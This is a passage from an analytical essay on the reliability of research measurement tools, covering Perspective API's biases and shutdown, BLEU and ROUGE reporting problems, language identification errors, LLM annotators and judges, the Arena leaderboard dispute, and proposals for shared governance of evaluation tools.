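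To fix this, Jigsaw added text from Wikipedia articles, which it assumed to be harmless, until the share of toxic examples for each word was closer to the share in the whole dataset. It tested the results on a list of 51 identity terms. Rieder and Skop accept that this works well for the listed terms, but somebody has to choose the list, and a group that isn't on it gets no protection.

Like academic classifiers, Perspective still over-flagged African American English. It also over-flagged slurs that members of a group use among themselves, and it missed a lot of hate speech that relies on hints and background knowledge.

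Perspective's scores also varied by language. In *Toxic bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2025) compared scores across languages for Twitter conversations and randomly chosen Wikipedia summaries. German texts consistently scored higher than texts in any other language. The Wikipedia result is particularly convincing because German encyclopedia entries are unlikely to be ruder than French ones. Anyone who used Perspective to compare online debate in Germany and France would probably have found a difference that came from the tool. Perspective could also score abusive text too low in some languages. In 2021, Ghosh and colleagues found that it gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97.

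Outsiders could measure these differences but not explain them, because Jigsaw didn't publish who the annotators were and kept much of the training text private. African American English might get high scores because of the annotators' beliefs, the instructions they were given or the choice of comments, and each cause would need a different remedy.

### One tool at both ends

These errors become harder to notice when developers use Perspective both to prepare a language model's training data and to test the model. Suppose a company scores millions of web pages, deletes those above 0.7 and trains a model on the rest. If the filter makes the same mistake as Jigsaw's early model, it deletes the announcement of the film festival, along with many other harmless texts about gay people. When the company then uses Perspective to test the model's output, a version that writes about the festival scores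 worse than one that avoids the subject, so the company keeps the version that avoids it.

Nobody in this process learns that the announcement was harmless, though reading the deleted pages or checking them with a different classifier might have revealed it. Hartmann and colleagues call this circular evaluation. A model that has learned Perspective's errors scores well because the standard contains the same errors.

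A loop like this can occur within a single paper. To make GPT-2 less toxic, Gehman and colleagues trained it further on web documents that Perspective had labelled non-toxic, then used Perspective to test it. The share of non-toxic prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 48% to 23%. Much of that improvement is probably real, since the researchers agreed with Perspective about most of GPT-2's texts. But some of it may come from GPT-2 learning to avoid text that Perspective wrongly flags as toxic, and Perspective's scores can't distinguish the two.

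Filtering is harder to check afterwards. Dodge and colleagues could work out what C4's blocklist had removed because the list was public and they had built a version of the corpus without applying it. To allow a similar check, a company that filters with Perspective would have to keep the deleted texts and let somebody read them. Hartmann and colleagues report that Google and DeepMind have filtered training data with the tool. They argue that models trained this way will be worse at understanding the communities whose language it over-flags. Chatbots would misunderstand these communities, as well as websites hiding their comments.

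The argument is sound, but nobody knows how large the effect is. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on qualitative evidence and their review of the literature. To measure the effect, researchers could train one model on filtered data and another on unfiltered data, have people rate the output of both, and check whether Perspective exaggerates the difference. The loop hides only the errors that filtering and testing share, so the company would find many of them if it tested its model with human raters or an unrelated classifier.

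### In Perspective's defence

The alternatives to Perspective were often worse. *HateDay* (Tonneau and colleagues, 2025), cited by Hartmann and colleagues, tested classifiers on tweets representing a single day on Twitter. Perspective was very poor at finding hate speech but still beat the academic models, so a researcher who switched to one of them on principle would have got less accurate results. Having people read everything was rarely possible, and Pozzobon and colleagues cite evidence that reading large amounts of abuse damages moderators' mental health.

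Perspective also seems to have worked for its intended purpose. Jigsaw reported in 2021 that The New York Times had opened more articles to comments, that toxic messages had fallen by 20% on the gaming platform FACEIT, which let users appeal to a human moderator, and that the Portuguese publisher Cofina needed 60% less human moderation. These are a company's claims about its own product, and the drop at FACEIT may partly reflect players learning to avoid the filter. A moderation tool that raises many false alarms can still be useful if people review its decisions. Most of the faults in this history caused harm when researchers treated the scores as final.

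Critics know so much about Perspective partly because Jigsaw was open about it. Jigsaw's own researchers published the finding that "I am a gay man" scored as toxic, and the company then held a public competition to reduce such bias. Rieder and Skop, who are outside researchers, could draw on interviews, documentation and public code, and they call the project an exception among the moderation tools of large internet companies. Hartmann and colleagues warn against concluding from the criticism that Perspective was worse than tools nobody can inspect.

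Jigsaw was open about Perspective's design and some of its data, but not about the annotators or the changes between versions. Researchers would have needed that information to explain the biases and compare results over time.

### The scores that will remain

Hartmann and colleagues set out ten requirements for a successor and preserved a record of Perspective's scores. Between 22 May and 28 August 2026 they sent it 77 datasets containing about 6.2 million texts, and got scores for 5.9 million. Most of the failures were in languages it doesn't support, such as Turkish and Finnish. Almost a third of the texts are news-site comments from Civil Comments. The release contains six scores for each text, for toxicity, severe toxicity, insults, profanity, threats and identity attacks. It also records when they made each request, because Perspective doesn't reveal which version produced a score.

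They published the scores with identifiers but not the texts, which remain under their original licences. Anyone who wants to use the scores has to get the original datasets and match the scores to the texts, and some social media posts may have disappeared.

The archive will let developers run a new classifier on the same texts and see where its scores differ from Perspective's. Researchers won't be able to use it to score new texts or to recover the older versions of Perspective behind most published results. Changes in Perspective's scores are easier to trace for RealToxicityPrompts than for most datasets, because researchers scored it in 2020, 2023 and 2026. That comparison won't be possible for a study that scored its own collection of tweets in 2019 and published only the averages.

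## Scoring scripts, language identifiers and AI judges as measuring tools

For years, machine translation researchers reported BLEU scores that readers couldn't safely compare, even though BLEU, their standard metric, was a published formula that anyone could compute. Measurement problems are therefore not limited to tools like Perspective API, which measured a vague concept, toxicity, and was a closed product that Google could change at any time.

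### How BLEU counts words

BLEU compares a system's translation with one or more human translations, the references. *TensorBLEU* (2025) gives the formula as

BLEU = BP × exp(Σₙ wₙ log pₙ),

where pₙ is the share of the system's n-word sequences that also occur in the reference. Researchers usually count sequences of one to four words and weight them equally (each wₙ is ¼), which makes the exponential the geometric mean of the four shares. Repeating "the" doesn't help a system, because each word or phrase counts at most as often as it occurs in the reference. The brevity penalty, BP, lowers the score of a translation that is shorter than the reference, so a system can't do well by translating only the easy words.

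Suppose the reference is "the minister resigned on Tuesday after the vote", and a system writes "quit" instead of "resigned". Seven of the system's eight words match, as do five of its seven two-word sequences, three of its six three-word sequences and two of its five four-word sequences. The product of these shares is 0.125, and its fourth root is 0.59, or 59 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. The system would get the same score if it wrote "slept", even though that changes the meaning.

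Such accidents matter less over a whole test set, where researchers pool the counts from thousands of sentences. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, accepts that BLEU agrees reasonably well with human judgment and has been good for the field. He objects to how tokenisation is handled, the step in which a program splits text into words and punctuation marks before counting. If the reference translation contains "rich-text" and a system writes "rich text", the system gets no credit when the program treats the compound as one word, but matches both words when the program splits it.

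Post scored one system's translations from a 2017 competition using several common ways of splitting the text. The same German-to-English translations scored between 31.2 and 33.0, depending on the method. Across twelve language directions the gap averaged about one point, and Post notes that many papers claimed smaller improvements than that. Ignoring capital letters also raised the German–English score from 31.2 to 32.5, and adding a second reference translation raised an English–Finnish score from 22.0 to 25.3.

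Authors often left these settings out. Post looked for them in seven influential papers and couldn't determine them for four, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

Post's remedy was SacreBLEU, a program that downloads the standard test sets itself, so users never handle the reference translations. It applies its own tokenisation and prints all its settings in a line of text that authors can copy into their papers. Post took the idea from parsing researchers, who had compared scores on the Penn Treebank for decades without this trouble because they all used the same script and settings file.

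The remedy suits the problem, because researchers only had to agree on a tokenisation, not find the best one. But a standard setting can be wrong for unusual text. *Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses* (2022) scores a sentence of sign language glosses (written labels for signs, such as "GERN1*"). The sentence scores 25.6 with SacreBLEU's default setting, which splits off the asterisks and counts them as matching words, and 10.2 without that splitting.

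### Faulty software for scoring summaries

ROUGE scores a system's summary by counting the words and phrases it shares with a human one, much as BLEU does for translations. *Rogue Scores* (Max Grusky, 2023) reviewed more than two thousand publications that used ROUGE and found that most left out settings needed to reproduce their scores. Thousands of papers had also relied on unofficial ROUGE packages whose programming errors produced incorrect scores. Since authors rarely cite their software, it is nearly impossible to tell which published scores are affected.

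Perspective's users could blame the company for hiding its changes. ROUGE's formula was public and people could read the faulty code, but few seem to have checked the code against the original.

Even when software computes ROUGE correctly, the score may not be a valid measure. Reiter (2022) wrote in *why is rouge so popular* that he knew of no solid evidence that ROUGE predicts how useful a summary is in practice, and that the little earlier work he had seen found no good correlation.

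### Identifying rare languages

People who build web corpora use a language identifier, a classifier that predicts what language a text is in. In *Language ID in the Wild*, Caswell, Breiner and colleagues (2020) trained identifiers for up to 1,629 languages, with a median F1 score of 97.9% on test data. They then ran similar identifiers on about 100 billion web documents and asked speakers of those languages, or of closely related ones, to read samples of the output. In the median language they checked, 5.5% of the sentences were in the right language.

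Much of the gap arises for the same mathematical reason that Perspective's flags were unreliable where toxic comments were rare. Caswell and colleagues imagine an identifier that finds 99% of the pages in a language and wrongly accepts one in 10,000 of the others. The table applies those rates to a web of 100 billion pages. The bottom row is their example, and the other two are for more common languages.

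| Pages in the language | Correctly collected | Wrongly collected | Share that is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 990 million | 9.9 million | 99% |
| 10 million | 9.9 million | 10 million | 50% |
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 10 million | 0.1% |

A test set with similar amounts of text in every language does not reveal this problem. Caswell and colleagues therefore want developers to report the false positive rate, especially for common languages such as English, along with the usual scores.

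The real errors also followed patterns. Half of the text collected as Oromo, a language of Ethiopia and Kenya, consisted of English sentences that contained the word "essay" at least three times. The identifier used short sequences of letters, and several of those in "essay" are very common in Oromo. The text collected as Varhadi was mostly garbled text from PDF files. Errors occurred even for Cherokee, which has its own script, because people online use Cherokee letters to decorate English.

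Caswell and colleagues tried three repairs. The first keeps a sentence only if at least 20% of its words are in a list of known words for that language. The second requires at least one distinctive word, such as "wetin", which is common in Nigerian Pidgin but doesn't occur in English. The third is a larger neural network, trained partly on the noisy web text. The table gives the percentage of sentences in the right language after each repair.

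| Language | No repair | Known words | Distinctive words | Larger network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oromo | 5 | 78 | 80 | 33 |
| Bhojpuri | 4 | 3 | 4 | 83 |
| Swiss German | 2 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| Median of languages checked | 5.5 | 52.5 | 47.5 | 71.2 |

No single fix worked for every language, so a builder has to check the output for each one. This is much easier than checking a toxicity score, since an Oromo speaker can usually tell at once whether a sentence is in Oromo. The audit by Kreutzer and colleagues found a year later that few builders had checked.

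### Language models as annotators

A large language model can apply almost any label a researcher describes. The researcher writes a prompt with the definitions and permitted labels, adds the text to be labelled, and uses a program to read the label from the model's answer. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 93 papers on this method in the social sciences. Of these, 85 recommended it, at least under some conditions, but 48 of the 85 disregarded validation. More than 80% of the papers tested OpenAI's GPT models, so many social scientists may be moving from dependence on one company's classifier to dependence on another's.

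Baumann and colleagues use "LLM hacking" for wrong scientific conclusions that result, intentionally or not, from a researcher's choice of model, prompt or other settings. The term comes from "p-hacking", which means trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result, but in LLM hacking the researcher's choices change the data themselves.

They took 37 annotation tasks from published datasets and had 18 models label the texts, with at least five prompts for each task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, for example whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis once with the human labels and once with the labels from every combination of model and prompt. A model's labels could produce a significant difference that the human labels did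 not, miss one that they did, or reverse its direction. The overall risk was

risk = (false positive rate + miss rate + reversal rate) / 2,

where the false positive rate covers hypotheses for which the human labels gave no significant difference, and the other two rates cover the rest.

The risk was 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest. A researcher who ignored the texts, answered "no difference" half the time and otherwise guessed a direction would have a risk of about 63% by this formula, so the smallest models were not much better than guessing. Missed effects were more common than invented ones. The risk also varied by task, from 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for some models on political ideology.

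Differences between prompts explained less than 1% of the variation in risk, so careful wording offered little protection. The models' accuracy explained 8%, and the nature of the task 21%. But someone who wanted a particular result could usually get it by trying different models and prompts. This produced a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference, and reversed 68.3% of the real differences. The number of combinations available, at least 90, helps explain these high figures. If each had only a 5% chance of a false positive, and the chances were independent, at least one of the 90 would produce one 99% of the time. The practical danger is that readers of the finished paper couldn't tell how many combinations had been tried.

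Baumann and colleagues treated the human labels as the truth, after removing texts on which annotators disagreed. But a second human team would also have labelled some texts differently and changed some borderline results, so the 31% does not measure the extra risk of using a model instead of a second team. Errors were most common, at nearly 70%, where the human labels gave a p-value close to the usual threshold of 0.05 and a few changed labels are enough to change the conclusion. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, are also well behind those of late 2026. Newer models should make fewer mistakes, though the study found that even highly accurate models could lead to wrong conclusions.

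Human labels were the best protection against false positives. Using only 100 human labels and no model labels gave a false positive rate of about 10%, while mixing human and model labels without correction gave 30% to 40%. Statistical corrections brought the rate down to the normal level but raised the miss rate by up to 60 percentage points, so researchers have to decide whether a false positive or a miss would be worse. Baumann and colleagues also advise them to register the model and prompt in advance and report every combination they tried. This takes almost no effort and would make deliberate LLM hacking much harder.

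### Do models match human annotators?

Kunilovskaya and colleagues provide some of the best recent evidence that AI judges can match human annotators. When they checked Gemini 3.1 Pro, its agreement with the final human labels had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.606, compared with 0.585 between pairs of people.

Those figures aren't directly comparable. The final labels came from discussion, which should have removed many slips, so a careful person would also agree more with those labels than with another person's. For a fairer comparison, Kunilovskaya and colleagues measured the model against the labels people gave before discussion. The model's alpha was 0.602, still slightly above the human figure, but its raw agreement was 74.8%, below the 79.2% between people.

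The two measures can disagree because the researchers averaged alpha over categories, some very rare. Annotators' nation of origin had so few positive cases that the alpha between people was negative, which lowered the human average. The model seems to have been about as consistent as one of the annotators, at least on these 72 annotation tasks from 41 papers.

That agreement doesn't make the model a good judge of toxicity or political ideology, because most of the categories concerned facts that a paper states or leaves out, such as what annotators earned. Agreement also doesn't show whether the errors cancel out. A model can make the same mistake in every paper, whereas twelve people make different ones. If the model tended to classify a vague remark about "compensation" as a report of payment, and such remarks became more common, its results would show an improvement in reporting that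 never happened.

Alpha also depended on the model, ranging from 0.42 to 0.61 across the six tested. The three open models received only parts of long papers, which may explain some of the difference.

Cost is a strong practical reason to use the method. Having people label 41 papers took an estimated €6,300 of staff time, while the model processed nearly 2,000 for €8,300. Few teams could have paid people to read all of those papers, so the realistic alternative was a much smaller study.

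### Language models as judges

Developers also use language models to judge other models. A judge reads a question and two answers and picks the better one, or scores a single answer. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people's preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. They also described how a judge can favour an answer because of its position, because it is longer, or because the judge wrote it.

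Position bias is the easiest to deal with. The developer runs each comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers, and counts a win only if the judge picks the same answer both times. Length bias is harder because longer answers are sometimes better, so removing all the advantage of length penalises useful detail. A judge's bias towards its own answers can create the same kind of loop as Perspective did if developers train a model on answers the judge favours and then evaluate it with the same judge. Using a judge from another company helps only if that judge has different biases.

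Agreement with people is also a limited standard here, because people may share the judge's weakness for long, confident answers.

### Leaderboards based on votes

Arena, the best-known ranking of chatbots, uses human judges. On the site, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a user types a prompt, reads answers from two models and votes for one. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) explains that the site hides the models' identities, so users can't favor a well-known model.

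Arena converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which takes the strength of each opponent into account. On the scale commonly used for such scores, the chance that model A beats model B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are their scores. According to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the ranking in late November 2026 with 1527 points, seven ahead of Gemini 4 Argon. By the formula, users would prefer Carbon 51% of the time. The models from seventh to tenth place were within two points of each other.

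In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on two million comparisons and found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model before choosing one to release. Meta tested 27 in the month before it launched Llama 4. If a company publishes only its highest score, luck will tend to have inflated that score.

The paper discloses that most of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They tested the effect of luck by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097.

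In its published reply, Arena points out that the margins of error of the identical copies overlap, so their scores don't differ meaningfully. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that can choose between two scores will choose the higher one even if the difference is meaningless.

Singh and colleagues simulated how much this helps, but their paper puts the gain at about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from Arena's side, objects that the result depends entirely on how much the simulated versions vary, an amount the researchers chose themselves. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and expects it to disappear as new votes come in.

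Arena's figure is the more believable estimate of how much luck alone can raise a score, though it may be too low for models with fewer votes. The identical copies had margins of roughly 20 points either way. If these are the usual 95% margins, the luckiest of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high on average. Even 11 points would matter in a close ranking, and in November 2026 they would have lifted a model from seventh place to third.

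The note also argues that a company may be choosing a version that is actually better, and that benchmarks are partly meant to help with that choice. This is a fair defence if the company wants to satisfy voters' preferences. It is weaker if readers take the ranking as a measure of general ability, since the chosen version may be better only at pleasing people who vote on Arena.

Singh and colleagues found some evidence of this narrower kind of improvement when they trained a model on different amounts of Arena data. The share of comparisons it won on ArenaHard, a set of prompts taken from Arena, rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the training mixture. The model improved little on other tasks. Arena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the result may not carry over to the real leaderboard. The result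 still suggests that access to Arena data is valuable, and Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of that data.

The two sides also disagreed about how much exposure open models got, but in this case mostly because they counted different things. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% and put the share at 40.9%. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models. Singh and colleagues counted another 29.7% for models with downloadable weights, which brings their total to 38.5%, close to Arena's.

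The blogger Simon Willison was disappointed that Arena's first response did not address companies discarding low scores. Arena later promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, the released model's score would be marked "provisional" until it had collected 2,000 new votes. That would remove most of the luck from the final score. Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to publish the score of every version tested, including those the companies withdrew, but Arena kept its policy of publishing results only for publicly available models. Arena has since built a substantial business with AI companies. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026.

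## The argument for scrutinising and jointly owning measurement tools

Arena decides which chatbot scores to publish, and Google decided to close Perspective API. In both cases researchers had no vote. Hartmann and colleagues argue from Perspective's closure that a research field should build and govern the measuring tools it relies on. Their argument has five steps:

1. Research findings depend on instruments. A study of rude politicians that uses a toxicity classifier inherits whatever the classifier misses.
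2. An instrument's errors can reach published results without anyone noticing, particularly if developers filter a model's training data and grade the model with the same tool.
3. People who don't control a tool can't fully examine it or keep it. Outsiders could measure Perspective's bias against some dialects, but they couldn't trace the cause.
4. Annotation schemes, agreement figures, decisions about datasets and tests of calibration (whether a score of 0.7 means what users think it means) therefore deserve the rigour and visibility that researchers give to model results.
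5. A field should therefore own its measuring tools.

Hartmann and colleagues present this argument as an extension of the criticism of datasets by Paullada, Sambasivan and others. Unlike a wrong label, which damages one dataset, a faulty classifier can put the same mistake into every dataset that people label with it.

### Scrutiny and ownership are separate claims

The fourth step follows from the first two, and one can accept it while rejecting the fifth. Pozzobon's team did not own Perspective, yet they showed that changes to it had reordered a ranking of 37 language models. Researchers who used ROUGE could read its code, but thousands of papers still relied on faulty versions.

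A university's data collection is another example of ownership without enough scrutiny. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of German bank customers' records in the machine learning collection at Irvine. Researchers use the dataset to test programs that predict who will repay a loan. Its documentation, dating from 1994, mixed up the codes for eight variables. Customers who owned their homes had the code 3 for housing, but the documentation gave 3 as the code for living rent-free. Ulrike Groemping traced the original German papers and donated a corrected version in 2019. The university had kept the dataset available for 25 years, longer than Google kept Perspective available, but the errors had stayed in the documentation all that time.

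A list of Perspective's faults is therefore not enough to justify joint ownership. Google could have fixed several of them without giving up ownership of the tool, by publishing each version's weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Anyone could then have kept a copy and rerun old studies. For the meantime, Hartmann and colleagues themselves advise using models with downloadable weights and clear version numbers, and many of those models come from companies.

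Conflict of interest is a better reason for joint ownership. The European Union's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act give platforms duties that depend on somebody being able to measure harmful content. Since 2024, platforms have cut moderation staff, loosened their rules and restricted researchers' access to data, according to Hartmann and colleagues. A platform that supplies the tool for checking its own compliance has an interest in the result. That is a reason for companies not to own the tool, but a public agency could own it just as well as a research field could. In the 1980s, for example, the US government's measurement agency looked after the shared speech data.

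### Ten requirements for a successor

Hartmann and colleagues derive ten requirements from Perspective's failures. The first five in the table are technical and the others concern governance.

| Requirement | What it asks of the people in charge | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Give every release a citable version, and record the model, dataset and metric behind each result | Scores changed without notice |
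| Validity | State what the tool measures, under what conditions, and where it stops applying | Researchers used toxicity scores to measure other things |
| Contextuality | Let users enter who is speaking, who is the target and what came before, and report when this is missing | The tool mistook quoted or reclaimed slurs for attacks |
| Uncertainty | Make the score reflect how far people agree | The score had no clear link to annotators' agreement |
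| Multilinguality | Test each language separately and publish the results | Performance varied between languages |
| Independence | Keep the tool open-source and outside any company's control, and never use it both to label training data and to grade the resulting model | One company could close it, and evaluation became circular |
| Transparency | Open the weights, training data and annotation schemes to outside auditors | Nobody could explain the biases |
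| Legitimacy | Define the construct with the communities it affects, and record lasting disagreements | Averages hid minority views |
| Accountability | Have independent auditors check the tool continuously, and publish what they find and what changed | Systematic errors went undetected |
| Sustainability | Spread the funding over several institutions | The only funder left |

Seven of the ten would apply to any measuring tool, including a program that scores translations. Uncertainty and legitimacy matter when people dispute the construct being measured. Hartmann and colleagues consider contextuality specific to abusive language.

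Under the uncertainty requirement, a joke that six in ten people would call toxic would score 0.6, even if the classifier were almost certain that most people would call it toxic.

The requirements of independence and transparency can conflict. Independence means that the same tool must not both label training data and grade the model, but transparency means publishing the tool's weights, which lets any developer use it for both. Organisers of shared tests have long withheld their test sets to prevent this kind of tuning. The builders of a successor could publish its classifier and withhold a set of human-labelled texts for the final evaluation, although auditors would then need private access to those texts.

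### Why the existing classifiers fall short

Hartmann and colleagues find that no available classifier meets the requirements of both reproducibility and validity. Detoxify's developers trained it on Jigsaw's competition data, so it inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's eighteen. According to its documentation, it scores swearing as toxic whatever the writer's tone or intent.

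OpenAI's free moderation service has thirteen fixed categories. Users can call it by a name that always points to the latest model, so the model they use may change, as Perspective's did.

Guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are language models that check text against a written policy. Users can download them and write the policy themselves, for instance to allow slurs that a speaker quotes to condemn them. Hartmann and colleagues object that whoever writes the policy then chooses the definition, and that people keep track of prompts no more carefully than companies kept track of models.

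That objection concerns users' habits more than the models. A researcher who saves the weights, settings and prompt can repeat the measurement years later, which nobody could do with Perspective. But guard models lack evidence that a given prompt measures the intended construct. Researchers could supply much of that evidence by testing prompts on texts that people have labelled, without training a new classifier.

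### The evaluation harness, MLCommons and Dynabench

Hartmann and colleagues point to three projects that already meet some of the requirements, though none measures toxicity the way Perspective did. The first is the lm-evaluation-harness, open-source software from the research group EleutherAI that runs language models through benchmarks. Each task has a version number, which contributors must raise when they make a change that could alter scores. They must also record the date, the code change and a description. If one model was scored under version 1 and another under version 2, readers know not to compare the scores directly.

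The harness does for whole benchmarks roughly what SacreBLEU's line of settings did for translation scores. But its version numbers track only the changes its contributors can see. If a task sent a model's answers to an outside classifier for scoring, the classifier's owner could alter the classifier and change the results while the task stayed at version 1.

MLCommons is their example of shared governance. It is a non-profit whose working group on AI risk includes people from industry, universities and civil society, and it maintains AILuminate, a public safety benchmark with numbered versions. It is organised under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, which covers business leagues. No single company can close its benchmarks, a protection that Perspective's users lacked. MLCommons fits less well with the demand for independence from any commercial entity, because companies can help run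 the benchmarks that grade their products.

Shared governance doesn't give everyone an equal chance to take part, either. In *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry*, von Laszewski, Brewer and colleagues (2025) draw on their experience in another MLCommons working group, on scientific computing. The barriers they list include high costs, scarce hardware and a shortage of people who know how to design benchmarks. Many practitioners also can't tell what a published result means for their own application, partly because benchmarks often report peak performance on machines that few of them have. Von Laszewski and colleagues propose courses in "benchmark carpentry", modelled on workshops that have taught scientists basic programming since 1998. A field that wanted to own its tools would need such courses to train maintainers.

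The third example is Dynabench, a platform for benchmarks that people keep updating as models improve. It began inside Meta, which transferred it to MLCommons in 2022 instead of shutting it down. Hartmann and colleagues call this the migration that Perspective never underwent. The transfer shows that a company can hand over a resource it no longer wants to run, but a handover doesn't fund the resource's later upkeep. Hartmann and colleagues don't report how Dynabench fared under MLCommons.

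### What happened to Papers With Code

Meta treated another shared resource, Papers With Code, differently. The catalogue, which Koch and colleagues used to study dataset reuse, started in 2018 as a community project linking papers to code and results. It joined Facebook's AI laboratory in 2019 with a promise that it would remain a "neutral, open and free resource" (López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca, 2026, *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible*). In 2020, Facebook AI's *New code completeness checklist and reproducibility updates* announced that the site's checklist for releasing code was part of the official NeurIPS submission process.

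Meta closed Papers With Code in July 2025. According to CodeSOTA's *Papers With Code alternative* (2026), a page from a competitor seeking its former users, the old address now leads to a list of trending papers on Hugging Face, and the leaderboards are gone. Visitors also lost the site's warnings. Longjohn and colleagues reproduce one from its page on Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures. The warning told people to stop using the dataset because its makers had withdrawn it over offensive content.

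The closure probably did less damage than López-Moreno and colleagues suggest. They say it destroyed information that nobody can fully recover, including old results tables and the links that outside contributors had made between papers and code. However, Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive* holds about 576,000 paper records, 300,000 links between papers and code, and 15,000 dataset entries, along with some of the results tables. Someone could use it to extend Koch's study past 2021, but not to 2026, because the archive is not updated.

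So much of the catalogue's data survived because it had an open licence, which Coursera gives as CC-BY-SA. This licence lets anyone copy and adapt the material if they credit the source and share the result on the same terms. Perspective's users had no such right to the model, so they could save its scores but couldn't keep the model to produce new ones. The catalogue's licence didn't ensure that people would keep adding records.

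The replacements also depend on a company. Hugging Face's official version accepts results only for models that are public on its site and work with its supported evaluation software, whereas Papers With Code took results from anywhere. In 2026 a member of Hugging Face's open-source team also began rebuilding the old leaderboards. Niels (2026) describes using AI agents to extract results from papers, starting with prominent ones, and checking the results personally. Automation means this takes far less work than it did in 2018, but one person's checking is a weak guarantee that a shared record is accurate.

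A commenter in the same online discussion, who claims to have managed Papers With Code at Facebook, regrets that the company let the community resource "rot" and considers Hugging Face a better steward than most. That may be true, but Facebook probably looked like a good steward in 2019 too. López-Moreno and colleagues conclude that journals and conferences should run such services themselves, and warn that even OpenReview, the widely used peer review platform, depends on continued funding.

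### Who would pay

Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that they have no cost estimate and that no durable funding model exists. Research grants don't last as long as infrastructure, and a toxicity classifier needs new tests as slang changes. They want three professional associations, the ACL, the ACM (for computing) and the ICA (for communication research), to set up a permanent working group with its own funding.

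An invented budget gives some idea of the cost. Suppose the group tests a downloadable model on 2,000 comments in each of 18 languages, with twelve people judging each comment. At 20 seconds each, the 432,000 judgments would take 2,400 hours and cost about $43,000 at $18 an hour. Several universities could easily share that. Two permanent engineers would probably cost several times as much every year, and grants for new research rarely cover such posts. The group could save money by letting researchers run the model on their own computers, so it wouldn't need to serve millions of requests a day as Google did.

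The missing cost estimate is therefore a serious gap in the proposal for a full successor with many classifiers and a public service, but a much weaker objection to a modest version that maintains test sets, version records and an archive.

### Privacy

A classifier that uses information about who is speaking, who is the target and what they said before needs more personal data than one that is given a single sentence. Publishing annotators' backgrounds exposes them too. Hartmann and colleagues recognise that the risk falls mostly on groups least able to bear it, such as people who receive a lot of abuse. They avoided part of the problem by leaving the texts out of their archive of Perspective scores.

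Running the classifier on a university computer would reduce one of these risks, because researchers wouldn't have to send anybody's conversation to Google. It wouldn't help with the conversations needed to train and test the classifier. For those, maintainers could publish general facts about the annotators and let approved auditors see the details. Outsiders could then check less than the transparency requirement is meant to allow, but that seems acceptable to avoid identifying a teenager who was bullied.

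### One definition for everyone

A joint body might also impose one official definition of toxicity on people who disagree about it. Social scientists often need categories that no general tool provides. *BenCSSmark* (Chatelain, Ollion and colleagues, 2026) describes Claesson's study of the messages citizens send to politicians. Claesson wanted to separate hateful messages from merely critical ones and count supportive ones too. No existing classifier did this, so she built her own.

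Hartmann and colleagues offer a reasonable answer by asking for several instruments with different constructs under shared governance, and for a record of systematic disagreement. BenCSSmark shows what such a collection might look like. It brings together 27 French datasets from social science projects, labels each with the concept its makers wanted to capture, and keeps every annotator's answer for the datasets its own team annotated. Chatelain and colleagues admit that this approach makes results harder to compare.

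Shared standards could still do harm if the body applied them too rigidly. Many of the datasets that Chatelain and colleagues value had only one expert annotator, so they have no agreement figures. A rule that every instrument must report inter-annotator agreement would exclude them. The expert could instead label some of the texts again months later, which would at least test consistency. It is safer for a joint body to require people to explain and test their definitions than to choose among them.

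### Commercial tools and academic careers

Jigsaw gives falling demand as one reason for closing Perspective, and some former users agree that better tools exist. Staff at Discourse, a company that makes forum software, advise customers on its support page *Google Perspective API* to switch to general language models, which they consider more flexible. This is probably good advice for forum moderators, who need help with today's comments and are hardly affected if next year's model scores the same comment differently.

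Researchers need consistent scores to compare one year with another, and they can't rely on a commercial model to stay available. They should also be wary of using a company's model to grade that company's own chatbot. But the objection does count against building a new classifier from scratch, because academic hate speech models did worse than Perspective on realistic data. If researchers insisted on their own model, their measurements could be independent but less accurate. They would do better to take the best downloadable model, keep to one version, and spend their money on human labels that reveal its errors. Those labels would still be useful when a better model appeared.

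Finding people to do this work may be harder than choosing the model. Hartmann and colleagues claim that earlier attempts at shared moderation tools stalled because universities count maintenance as service rather than research. They name no such attempts, so the claim is hard to check, but it fits what practitioners told Sambasivan's team about data work.

In 2026, NeurIPS opened a track for evaluations and datasets and another for papers that try to reproduce earlier results. Longjohn and colleagues suggest giving datasets permanent identifiers so that researchers can cite them directly and credit their makers. These measures mostly reward people for publishing a tool or a study. They do little for someone who corrects the tool's documentation five years later and needs a salary for that work more than citations.

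### Benchmarking as a structural injustice

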